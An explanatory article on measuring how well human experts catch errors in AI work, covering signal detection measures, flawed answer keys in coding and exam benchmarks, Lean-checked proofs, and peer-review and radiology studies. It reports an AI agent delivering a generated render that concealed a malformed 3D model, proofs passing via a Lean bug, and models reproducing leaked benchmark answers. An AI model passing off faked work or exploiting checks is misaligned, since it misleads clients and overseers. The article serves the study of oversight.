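# Tracking how accurately experts judge AI work as models improve

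## What does it mean to judge AI work accurately?

Judging AI work accurately means approving the outputs that are right and rejecting the ones that are wrong. Doctors, programmers, teachers and lawyers increasingly judge AI work as part of their jobs, because AI systems produce drafts, code and analyses faster than people can. To test whether experts keep this skill as the systems improve, researchers can give them outputs of known quality, score their verdicts, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor score for this test, even though it is the obvious one.

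The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark run by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives AI agents real freelance commissions, and human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. One client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, site photos and measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking render. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the picture came from an image generator and that the actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture could reasonably have approved the work, but opening the 3D file would have given them good reason to reject it.

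Mistakes like the first evaluator's harm both model training and clients. Developers use human verdicts to train models, so approving a fake render rewards the next model for faking. The client who accepts the render has a drawing of a bathroom that nobody has designed. Laws and guidelines in many countries now call for human oversight of high-risk AI, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors.

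Using another AI as the judge does not yet remove the need for human experts. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on four earlier models until it accepted about 3% of their work, as the human evaluators had. On GPT-5.5, the same judge accepted 17.9% of the work, while the humans accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but its acceptance rate no longer matched the humans' on the newer model. Human experts could also become less accurate when judging newer models, and only a test would reveal it.

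### Agreement, preference and guessing the author

Measuring experts' accuracy in the strict sense requires an answer key, a record of which items are sound and which are flawed. Testers must establish it by some means other than the judgments they are testing, and finding such a means is hard. Much research on "human evaluation" has no answer key, so it measures something other than accuracy in this sense.

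Studies often measure accuracy by how much experts agree, but experts can agree on a wrong answer. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in a stage called Prophase I, but cells copy their DNA before division starts. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the point.

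Agreement can also rise for reasons that have little to do with skill. When the same raters scored the videos again with an AI's scores and reasons in front of them, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores also moved somewhat closer to the answer key, but agreement would have risen even if they had all moved towards the same wrong score.

Some testers use agreement among referees as a substitute for truth because nothing better is available. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of AI proofs in research mathematics, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. The benchmark keeps a proof only if every referee wanted major revisions or every referee found it essentially flawless, which left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The filter is sensible, but it removes the proofs that were hard to judge.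 It also can't catch an error that all the referees miss, and first verdicts in this field are sometimes overturned. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), for example, retracts the company's earlier view that one proof was likely correct.

Judging which work is preferable is different from finding its errors. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They weigh correctness, but also structure, style, format and looks. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models in the first round, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than a human professional's. It stood out on aesthetics, while GPT-5 stood out on accuracy, so the order might have been different if the experts had marked only errors. A ranking also produces a winner when every candidate is wrong, so an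 expert can rank well without ever having to say that a piece of work is unacceptable.

Even the wording of the request can affect experts' judgments. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) reports that two annotators with legal training assessed four AI systems on 27 questions. They rated one system best for completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, but ranked another first overall. Two annotators are weak evidence, but the same two people made both judgments about the same answers.

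Identifying who wrote a text is different from judging whether it is correct. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, where chance would be 50%. Results like this don't show whether experts can judge AI work, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that experts no longer can. A lecturer can spot a false claim in an essay without knowing who wrote it, and recognizing an essay as AI-written doesn't establish whether it is right. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked annotators which of two answers looked more like a real user's and, separately, which they would endorse, but neither question measures correctness.

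### Two kinds of mistake

A judge whose verdicts are checked against an answer key can make two kinds of mistakes, approving flawed work and rejecting sound work. The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the judge rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the judge rejects. Error prevalence is the share of all items shown that are flawed, which depends on the test or the AI, not on the judge.

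The rate at which a reviewer catches errors and its false positive rate are only informative together. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives. Without them, we can't tell how good 71 is, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have caught nearly every error. The 93 needs even more caution, because combining the systems' objections also combines their unfounded ones.

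Signal detection theory combines the two rates into two more useful numbers. In this model, every output raises some amount of suspicion in the judge. Flawed outputs raise more on average than sound ones, but both vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The judge rejects any output that raises more suspicion than some threshold. Discrimination, d′ ("dee-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, or how far apart flawed and sound work look to the judge. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both numbers in much the same way.

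Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two rates are enough to work out both numbers:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A judge whose catch rate equals their false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0 and is doing no better than chance. A positive c means the judge leans towards approving, and a negative c means they lean towards rejecting.

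The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. A tester who collects only "approve" or "reject" at a single setting of the line cannot check this. The formulas also break down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a count to the cell that causes the problem, as *Mistaking imagination for reality* does in a mental imagery experiment that uses the same two formulas.

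Papers also differ about what a "hit" is. For Chen and colleagues it is the rejection of flawed work, which makes their hit rate a catch rate. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a hit is the acceptance of correct AI advice and a false alarm is the acceptance of incorrect advice. Swapping the convention leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, so a reader who misses the switch will take a lenient judge for a strict one. (That paper also counts only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, so its rates would not be comparable even after the conversion.)

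d′ measures how well people tell two categories apart, whatever those categories are. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports a d′ of 0.77 on one kind of task and 0.27 on another for people telling GPT-5's responses from human ones. These are valid measures of how well people identify authorship, but they don't belong in a series on how well people catch errors.

### One hundred outputs

Take an invented case. An AI produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are flawed, and three reviewers go through all of them.

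| Reviewer | Flawed outputs rejected (of 10) | Sound outputs rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | undefined | undefined |
| Checks, leans towards approval | 6 | 9 | 87% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Same discrimination, stricter | 7.8 on average | 19.9 on average | 78% | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 AI outputs, 10 of which are flawed. The first approves everything, which makes them right 90 times but useless, since they catch no flaws. The second catches 6 of the 10 flawed outputs and approves 81 of the 90 sound ones, for 87 correct verdicts. Of the 85 outputs the second reviewer approves, 4 are flawed, or just under 5%, compared with 10% before review. This reviewer flags 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, their d′, which measures how well they tell flawed work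 from sound work, is about 1.5. Their c, which measures bias, is about 0.5, meaning they lean toward approving.

The first reviewer has the higher accuracy because accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. The second reviewer prevents six misses but raises nine false alarms, which is a better result if a miss does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is clearly true for a drug dose or a bridge. It may not be true for a batch of advertising slogans, in which case approving everything is a defensible policy, though it would be odd to call it expert judgement.

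The third reviewer is just as skilled as the second at telling sound work from flawed work, but is nine points less accurate because they use a different threshold for judging work sound.

Prevalence does similar mischief. Keep the second reviewer's two rates fixed and let half of the outputs be flawed: accuracy is 75%. Let only 2 in 100 be flawed and it is 89%. As models improve and their errors thin out, a tester who tracked accuracy alone would see the reviewer getting steadily better without any change in the reviewer. (In practice the rates may not stay fixed, since rare errors can affect how closely inspectors look.)

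d′ is also unsafe to report on its own. For a reviewer who approves everything, the half-count repair changes the catch rate from zero to roughly 5% and the false-alarm rate from zero to roughly 0.6%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. This reviewer does not distinguish flawed work from sound work at all, and the 0.9 comes entirely from having 10 flawed items and 90 sound ones. A tester who published it without the catch rate would mislead people.

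Accuracy alone can hide how well raters detect errors. In the second round of their study, Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The raters knew that the AI could be mistaken but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of 80 correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Their accuracy over those 106 scores was about 79%, only slightly above the 75% they would have earned by approving everything.

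Judges' thresholds for flagging an error also shift in practice, at least among AI judges. Chen and colleagues had five language models review recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied how detailed an account of its checking came with each recommendation, and whether the evidence carried labels naming the option it described. Catch rates stayed at 99% or above across the five models. In the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most detailed one. Accuracy alone would make that model look like a worse judge, without showing that it still caught the errors and had become far more suspicious of everything else. By contrast, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two kinds of AI help can leave people's overall performance the same while moving their threshold for what counts as enough evidence.

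So tracking a single accuracy figure is not enough. A usable record gives the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence for each round of testing, and d′ and c can be calculated from the first two.

### Who counts as an expert

Patwardhan and colleagues required the experts for *GDPval* to have at least four years in their occupation and a strong résumé, and to go through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, but two of them judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time. The raters of the teaching videos needed only an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. This much lower requirement allowed an error in the meiosis video to get past them.

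An expert judge of AI work is someone who could find an error in the particular piece of work being judged without taking the AI's word for it. Years in a profession are probably the wrong measure of this. A cardiologist, for example, may not qualify as an expert on a dermatology report. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small exercise in which experts reviewed the points where they had disagreed with a model. Those whose field was only near the topic deferred to the model more often than those who knew the exact question.

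Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online by the task, are cheaper than experts but usually a weak substitute. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), their median agreement with experts was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. The higher ratings are more worrying for catching errors, because generous raters let more bad work through. Crowds do better on some material. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that workers' ratings of how truthful statements were rose in step with expert labels. But members of the public can often look up whether a statement is true, while finding malformed geometry in a good-looking 3D model of a bathroom takes someone who can open the file and knows what a sound model looks like.

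## How can a test know which AI outputs are right?

Testers can get an answer key by holding back answers that specialists wrote in advance, running automated tests on code, having a computer check a mathematical proof, planting errors in correct work, or waiting for events to show which answer was right. Each method suits only some kinds of work. Auditors have often found a surprising number of mistakes in published keys.

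### Answers written in advance

Specialists can write questions and answers and keep them private. Testers then put the questions to an AI model, compare its final answers with the specialists' answers, and show the model's outputs to the experts whose judgement they want to measure. This works for subjects with short, settled answers, such as pharmacology or the wording of a statute, but not for a bathroom design, which can be good in many ways, or for questions on which qualified experts never agree. Comparing only final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked, so an expert who rejects an output because it reaches the right answer by a bad argument will be counted as raising a false alarm.

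The test's answers have to stay private because developers train models on text from the web. A model trained on the answers will repeat them, and the experts will have fewer mistakes to catch.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected very hard questions from specialists in many subjects and kept some of them private. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, later used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement lower, at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough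 to count. Even 15.4% is too high for an answer key meant to score good judges.

The organisers probably made this worse by looking for questions that leading models got wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly still appears to fail, so questions with wrong official answers pass this filter easily. Any tester who selects items for difficulty runs the same risk, and testers will want harder items as models improve.

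### Automated tests for code

Testers can run code to see whether it works. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, uses problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, along with tests that check that nothing else broke. Testers can grade thousands of outputs this way with little effort, but passing the tests doesn't show that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

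The tests can be wrong too. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the 500 contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82.

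The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it covers only problems that a model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the 500, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

Most of the defects made the tests reject good code. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't mention. One description mentioned only one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests checked for three.

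OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark partly for this reason and partly because the answers had leaked. Every leading model it tested could, for some tasks, reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a required parameter that the description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI could no longer tell how much of any gain came from better programming.

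OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete code could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

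Errors in the tests can make an expert's correct judgment of code look wrong. An expert who rightly approves code that the tests reject appears to have missed a flaw, and one who rightly rejects code that the tests pass appears to have raised a false alarm.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics can have a much stronger answer key. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter how long the proof is or whether anyone understands it.

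Lean can provide an answer key for AI mathematics that few experts could check by hand. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal model on long-open problems, each with a Lean proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs take up 20.6 MB, about 379 times as much as the statements, which take up 55.6 KB. People who trust Lean's kernel to check the proofs only need to read the statements.

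People still need to read formal statements, because a proof assistant's kernel can't check that a statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and 2 divided by 0 is also 0. A formula that looks right can therefore make a different claim from the intended one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a statement that could be proved only because its assumptions contradicted each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The paper's software searched versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and raised 4,833 warnings. It could prove that 398 of them were real defects.

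Experienced people also make these mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote 50 theorems from a leading journal in Lean by hand, and colleagues reviewed each one. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven other papers, the audits showed that the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team fixed the 11, and nobody had reported another mistake by the time they wrote the paper. The audits seem to have worked well, but an answer key checked only by human reviewers would have been wrong for more than a fifth of its statements.

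A dispute over one of OpenAI's ten results shows what Lean's kernel can settle. The result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. Kallel and El Louadi report that a critic said OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this, and the argument was still going four weeks later. But the formal statement includes that property and, by Kallel and El Louadi's own account, defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups have it. Specialists would still have to check the definitions in the 223-line statement file, where OpenAI wrote 22 of its own instead of importing them from Lean's shared library. Kallel and El Louadi, however, think reading the statement could not settle this kind of dispute.

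Testers also need to check how Lean accepted a proof. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, or add an unproved claim as an axiom, and the file will still compile. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that graders in a mathematics contest gave only partial credit to entries that relied on known theorems in this way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without the kernel's usual check. At least three proofs that an AI prover's developers had presented as valid depended on this bug.

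Scoring human referees raises a further problem, because they read an argument in ordinary language, and a Lean proof of the theorem doesn't show that this argument works. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) cites three recent corrections to statistics papers, two of which repaired the proof of a theorem that was true all along. An answer key that recorded only whether the theorem was true would have marked both faulty proofs as sound.

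Their software deals with this by having AI agents translate the paper's own argument into Lean, step by step. One demonstration uses a false lemma, that x² ≥ x for every real number x. The software stops at the step it can't justify, and then Lean disproves the lemma with x = ½, since ¼ is less than ½. Given versions of three published papers from before their public corrections, the software found the known error at the right step each time.

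Some errors make a paper hard to classify as sound or flawed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a published theorem in quantum computing theory with a printed condition that was 400 times too weak. The theorem's conclusion still held once the condition was fixed. Testers would have to decide in advance whether a referee who approved such a paper made a mistake.

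A failed attempt to translate a proof into Lean also doesn't show that the proof is wrong. In a test on one of its developers' own papers, *PaperFormalizer* (2026) proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two. A tester couldn't simply label the other seven sound or flawed. Lean's library lacks many of the definitions that modern research uses, and the gaps are larger in some fields than in others. Browning and colleagues could state the main results of 8 of 13 combinatorics papers in Lean, but none of 16 on topological groups and Lie groups. For now, a test of referees built on Lean would be heavily weighted towards a few fields.

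Nobody appears to have published a study that scores human referees using Lean as the answer key. *LeanSide* (2026) does the reverse, scoring a Lean-based system against experts' marks on 137 student proofs. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) comes a little closer, using Lean to re-examine formal statements that an earlier review had rejected. Four of them were provably equivalent to versions that human reviewers had accepted. This suggests that some of the rejections were mistaken but doesn't prove it, because any two true theorems are equivalent in this sense.

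### Planted errors and natural errors

Testers can also put a mistake into work they know is right. Because they know where the mistake is, they can check that a judge rejected the work for the right reason. Planting errors takes little effort and works in almost any field, provided the original work really was sound.

Software engineers have planted bugs in programs since the 1970s, originally to estimate how many real bugs remained. Suppose one engineer plants 20 bugs, and a colleague finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the colleague has found about three quarters of the real bugs too, so about 10 of 40 remain. If the planted bugs are easier to find, more than 10 remain. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reviews this work and reports that the estimates were good for bugs that are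 easy to find and poor for difficult ones. People find it hard to invent the kinds of mistakes they make by accident.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than errors an AI makes itself. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 AI models to review code that describes computer hardware. For 42 designs, the study included both a planted bug and a natural one that an AI had made while writing the code. The models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 natural ones. They wrongly rejected the correct versions at about the same rate, 21% and 22%, so the gap comes from the bugs. Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to catch because they sit inside code that the AI wrote to look right, while a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

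*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap. It tests a system of automated checks that withholds doubtful answers to questions about a database. Checks that followed fixed rules withheld every planted error of the kind they covered, and checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70–90%. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld a third or more of the correct answers used as controls. If those controls were typical, the system could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, which the tests with planted errors did not show.

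Both studies scored automated judges, so neither shows the size of the gap for human experts. The gap may also depend on how testers make the errors. In *Wronging a Right* (2018), researchers trained software to produce grammar mistakes like those of language learners, then mixed 50 of its sentences with 50 real ones. One person trying to pick out the artificial sentences found between 14% and 28% of them, depending on the method that produced them. So planted errors can look natural, at least in grammar, but they may still be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

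Natural errors are the ones people will meet in practice, but testers can only use the ones they find, which are likely to be the easier ones. It therefore seems best to include both natural and planted errors and report a catch rate for each. A high catch rate on planted errors alone is weak evidence that an expert would catch a model's own mistakes.

### Outcomes that arrive later

For some work, later events show whether the AI's output was right. A weather forecast turns out right or wrong, and a biopsy or the course of an illness can confirm a diagnosis. Testers record experts' verdicts on the output, then score those verdicts once the outcome is known. This method suits forecasting, medicine and lending. The answer can't have been in the AI's training data, because it didn't exist yet.

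Some outcomes take too long to become known. One paper that She and Wang checked, on a statistical method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, contained a gap that its authors corrected seven years after posting the paper. If it took that long to learn whether experts had judged the outputs of today's models correctly, those models would be out of use by then. Testers could keep the verdicts on file and score them later, but the scores would show how accurate experts had been, too late to serve as a warning.

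Outcomes can also be missing for the cases that matter. If a loan officer rejects an AI's recommendation to lend, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Doctors mostly order biopsies when they already suspect something, so errors that everybody overlooked may never enter the answer key. A single outcome can also mislead, since one dry day doesn't show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong.

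### What a wrong key does to the score

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of items, and the answer key is wrong on 10% of them. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the judge and the key are both right 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time and both wrong 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. They agree in both cases, so the judge's measured accuracy is 86%. Even a perfect judge would score only 90%. Of the 14 apparent mistakes in every 100 verdicts, 9.5 come from errors in the key and 4.5 from errors by the judge.

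Errors in the key can distort the catch rate much more. Suppose the judge catches 95% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and the key still mislabels 10% of each. Out of 1,000 items, 100 are really flawed. The key marks 90 of these as flawed, along with 90 of the 900 sound items. The judge rejects about 86 of those 90 flawed items and 4 or 5 of the 90 sound ones, or 90 out of 180, so the measured catch rate is 50% instead of 95%.

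| Share of items really flawed | Measured accuracy | Measured catch rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured d′ (true value 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 14% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 86% | 50% | 6% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 86% | 34% | 6% | 1.2 |

An answer key that marks some sound outputs as flawed is a serious problem for anyone tracking experts over time. As models improve, fewer of their outputs are flawed, so these mistakes make up a larger share of the items marked as flawed. The measured catch rate then falls from 86% to 34%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Testers could easily conclude that the newer models' errors had become harder to spot.

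A few mislabeled items can distort a test's results. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly buggy hardware designs worked as intended and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had appeared to miss.

If testers know the key's error rate, they can correct the measured accuracy by subtracting that rate and dividing the result by one minus twice the rate. Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.95, the judge's true accuracy. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's errors. If every mistake the judge made were also in the key, the measured accuracy would be 95%, and if none were, it would be 85%. Shared mistakes are quite likely when the key's writers have the same training as the judges. The 12 raters who accepted the wrong account of meiosis would have scored well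 against a key written by one of them.

To learn how often the answer key is wrong, testers have to audit a random sample of it. If they check only the items on which the experts and the key disagree, they will find the errors that count against the experts but miss the ones the experts share, so each correction can only raise the experts' scores.

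## How well did expert inspectors catch errors before AI?

Experts missed many errors before AI produced any of the work they checked. If radiologists or programmers catch 40% of the flaws in a new model's output, their accuracy has declined only if they used to catch more in comparable work. Researchers have measured how well journal reviewers, radiologists, airport screeners and forensic examiners perform by showing them items whose true status the testers already knew.

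### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to specialists, who point out its faults and recommend whether to publish it. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) tested how well reviewers find faults by inventing a manuscript about a migraine drug trial and putting 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to 262 people who reviewed for an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and about two thirds of these reviewers didn't realize that the results failed to support the conclusions.

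Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers didn't change this, nor did making reviewers sign their reports. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retells the experiment as a dialogue between Socrates and a journal editor, who says that a few reviewers found four or five of the errors and quite a lot found none.

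The largest of these experiments also tested training. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited about 600 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers on randomised trials and sent the papers out several months apart. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on predatory publishing. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the averages for all groups combined.

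| Experiment | Reviews received | Planted errors | Average found | Did training help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 34% | Not tested |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) | Not tested |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 (29%, 30% and 33%) | Slightly, and the gain faded |

On the second paper, reviewers who had studied at home found 3.14 major errors, those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, and the untrained group found 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71. The difference between trained and untrained reviewers was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for first-round scores and the number of comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, concludes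 that training may slightly improve error detection, from 2.7 to 3.25 errors out of nine. This is probably not independent support, because the estimate rests on one trial with 418 reviewers and its figures match those for the *BMJ* reviewers' third paper.

Experts' scores can change over time even without training. The untrained group found an average of about 2.6 major errors in the first paper, as the other groups did, then 2.13 in the second and 2.71 in the third. The papers probably differed in difficulty. Weaker reviewers also dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Without an untrained group, a tester would have seen only the trained reviewers' improvement from 2.58 to 3.0 and could easily have credited all of it to training.

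Reviewers did much better when measured by whether they recommended rejecting the paper. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, 117 of the 199 who made a recommendation favored rejection. On the second *BMJ* paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers and 92% of those who had studied at home did. But a manuscript with many errors gives a reviewer many chances to object. A reviewer with only a 30% chance of noticing each error will notice at least one of nine 96% of the time, if the chances are independent.

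Planting many errors in one paper may also reduce the share that reviewers report. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Radiologists are similarly less likely to report a second abnormality in an image after reporting the first. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that finding the first abnormality can draw their attention away from others that look different, and that they don't simply stop searching early.

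None of the three experiments sent reviewers a paper without inserted errors, so the reviewers' false-alarm rates are unknown, as they are for Litvak's AI reviewers. The trained reviewers may simply have started objecting to more things, whether or not they were errors.

### Rare targets

Unlike journal reviewers, who expect to find faults, radiologists who screen women for breast cancer see only three or four cancers in every thousand cases, and they seem to miss more of them because they are so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, in which volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect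 with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran the most realistic test. They secretly added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 50 of the patients, and the other 50 had stayed free of it for at least two years. They added the mammograms slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published rates.

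| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clinical work | about 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible, since each was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers and seven were found by all six. The higher c in the clinic means the radiologists leaned more towards calling a case healthy there. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic, but with only 50 cancers, each read once, a gap of 0.4 could easily be chance.

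The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, no patient's treatment depended on the verdict, and everyone knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful there. That seems reasonable, although people may also try harder when they know they are being tested. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run. Radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory study with 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy cases.

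A judge who leans towards "nothing wrong" when flaws are rare isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the signal detection model, the c that gives the most correct verdicts is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of flawed items and ln is the natural logarithm. If half the items are flawed, the best c is 0. If 1% are flawed and d′ is 1.8, the best c is about 2.6, and a judge who used it would catch only about 5% of the flaws. The radiologists moved their threshold much less than that. They caught 70% of the cancers, presumably because they regard a missed cancer as far worse than an unnecessary follow-up examination. By the standard of counting correct verdicts, they were too cautious in the clinic. By the standard of saving lives, they may not have been cautious enough.

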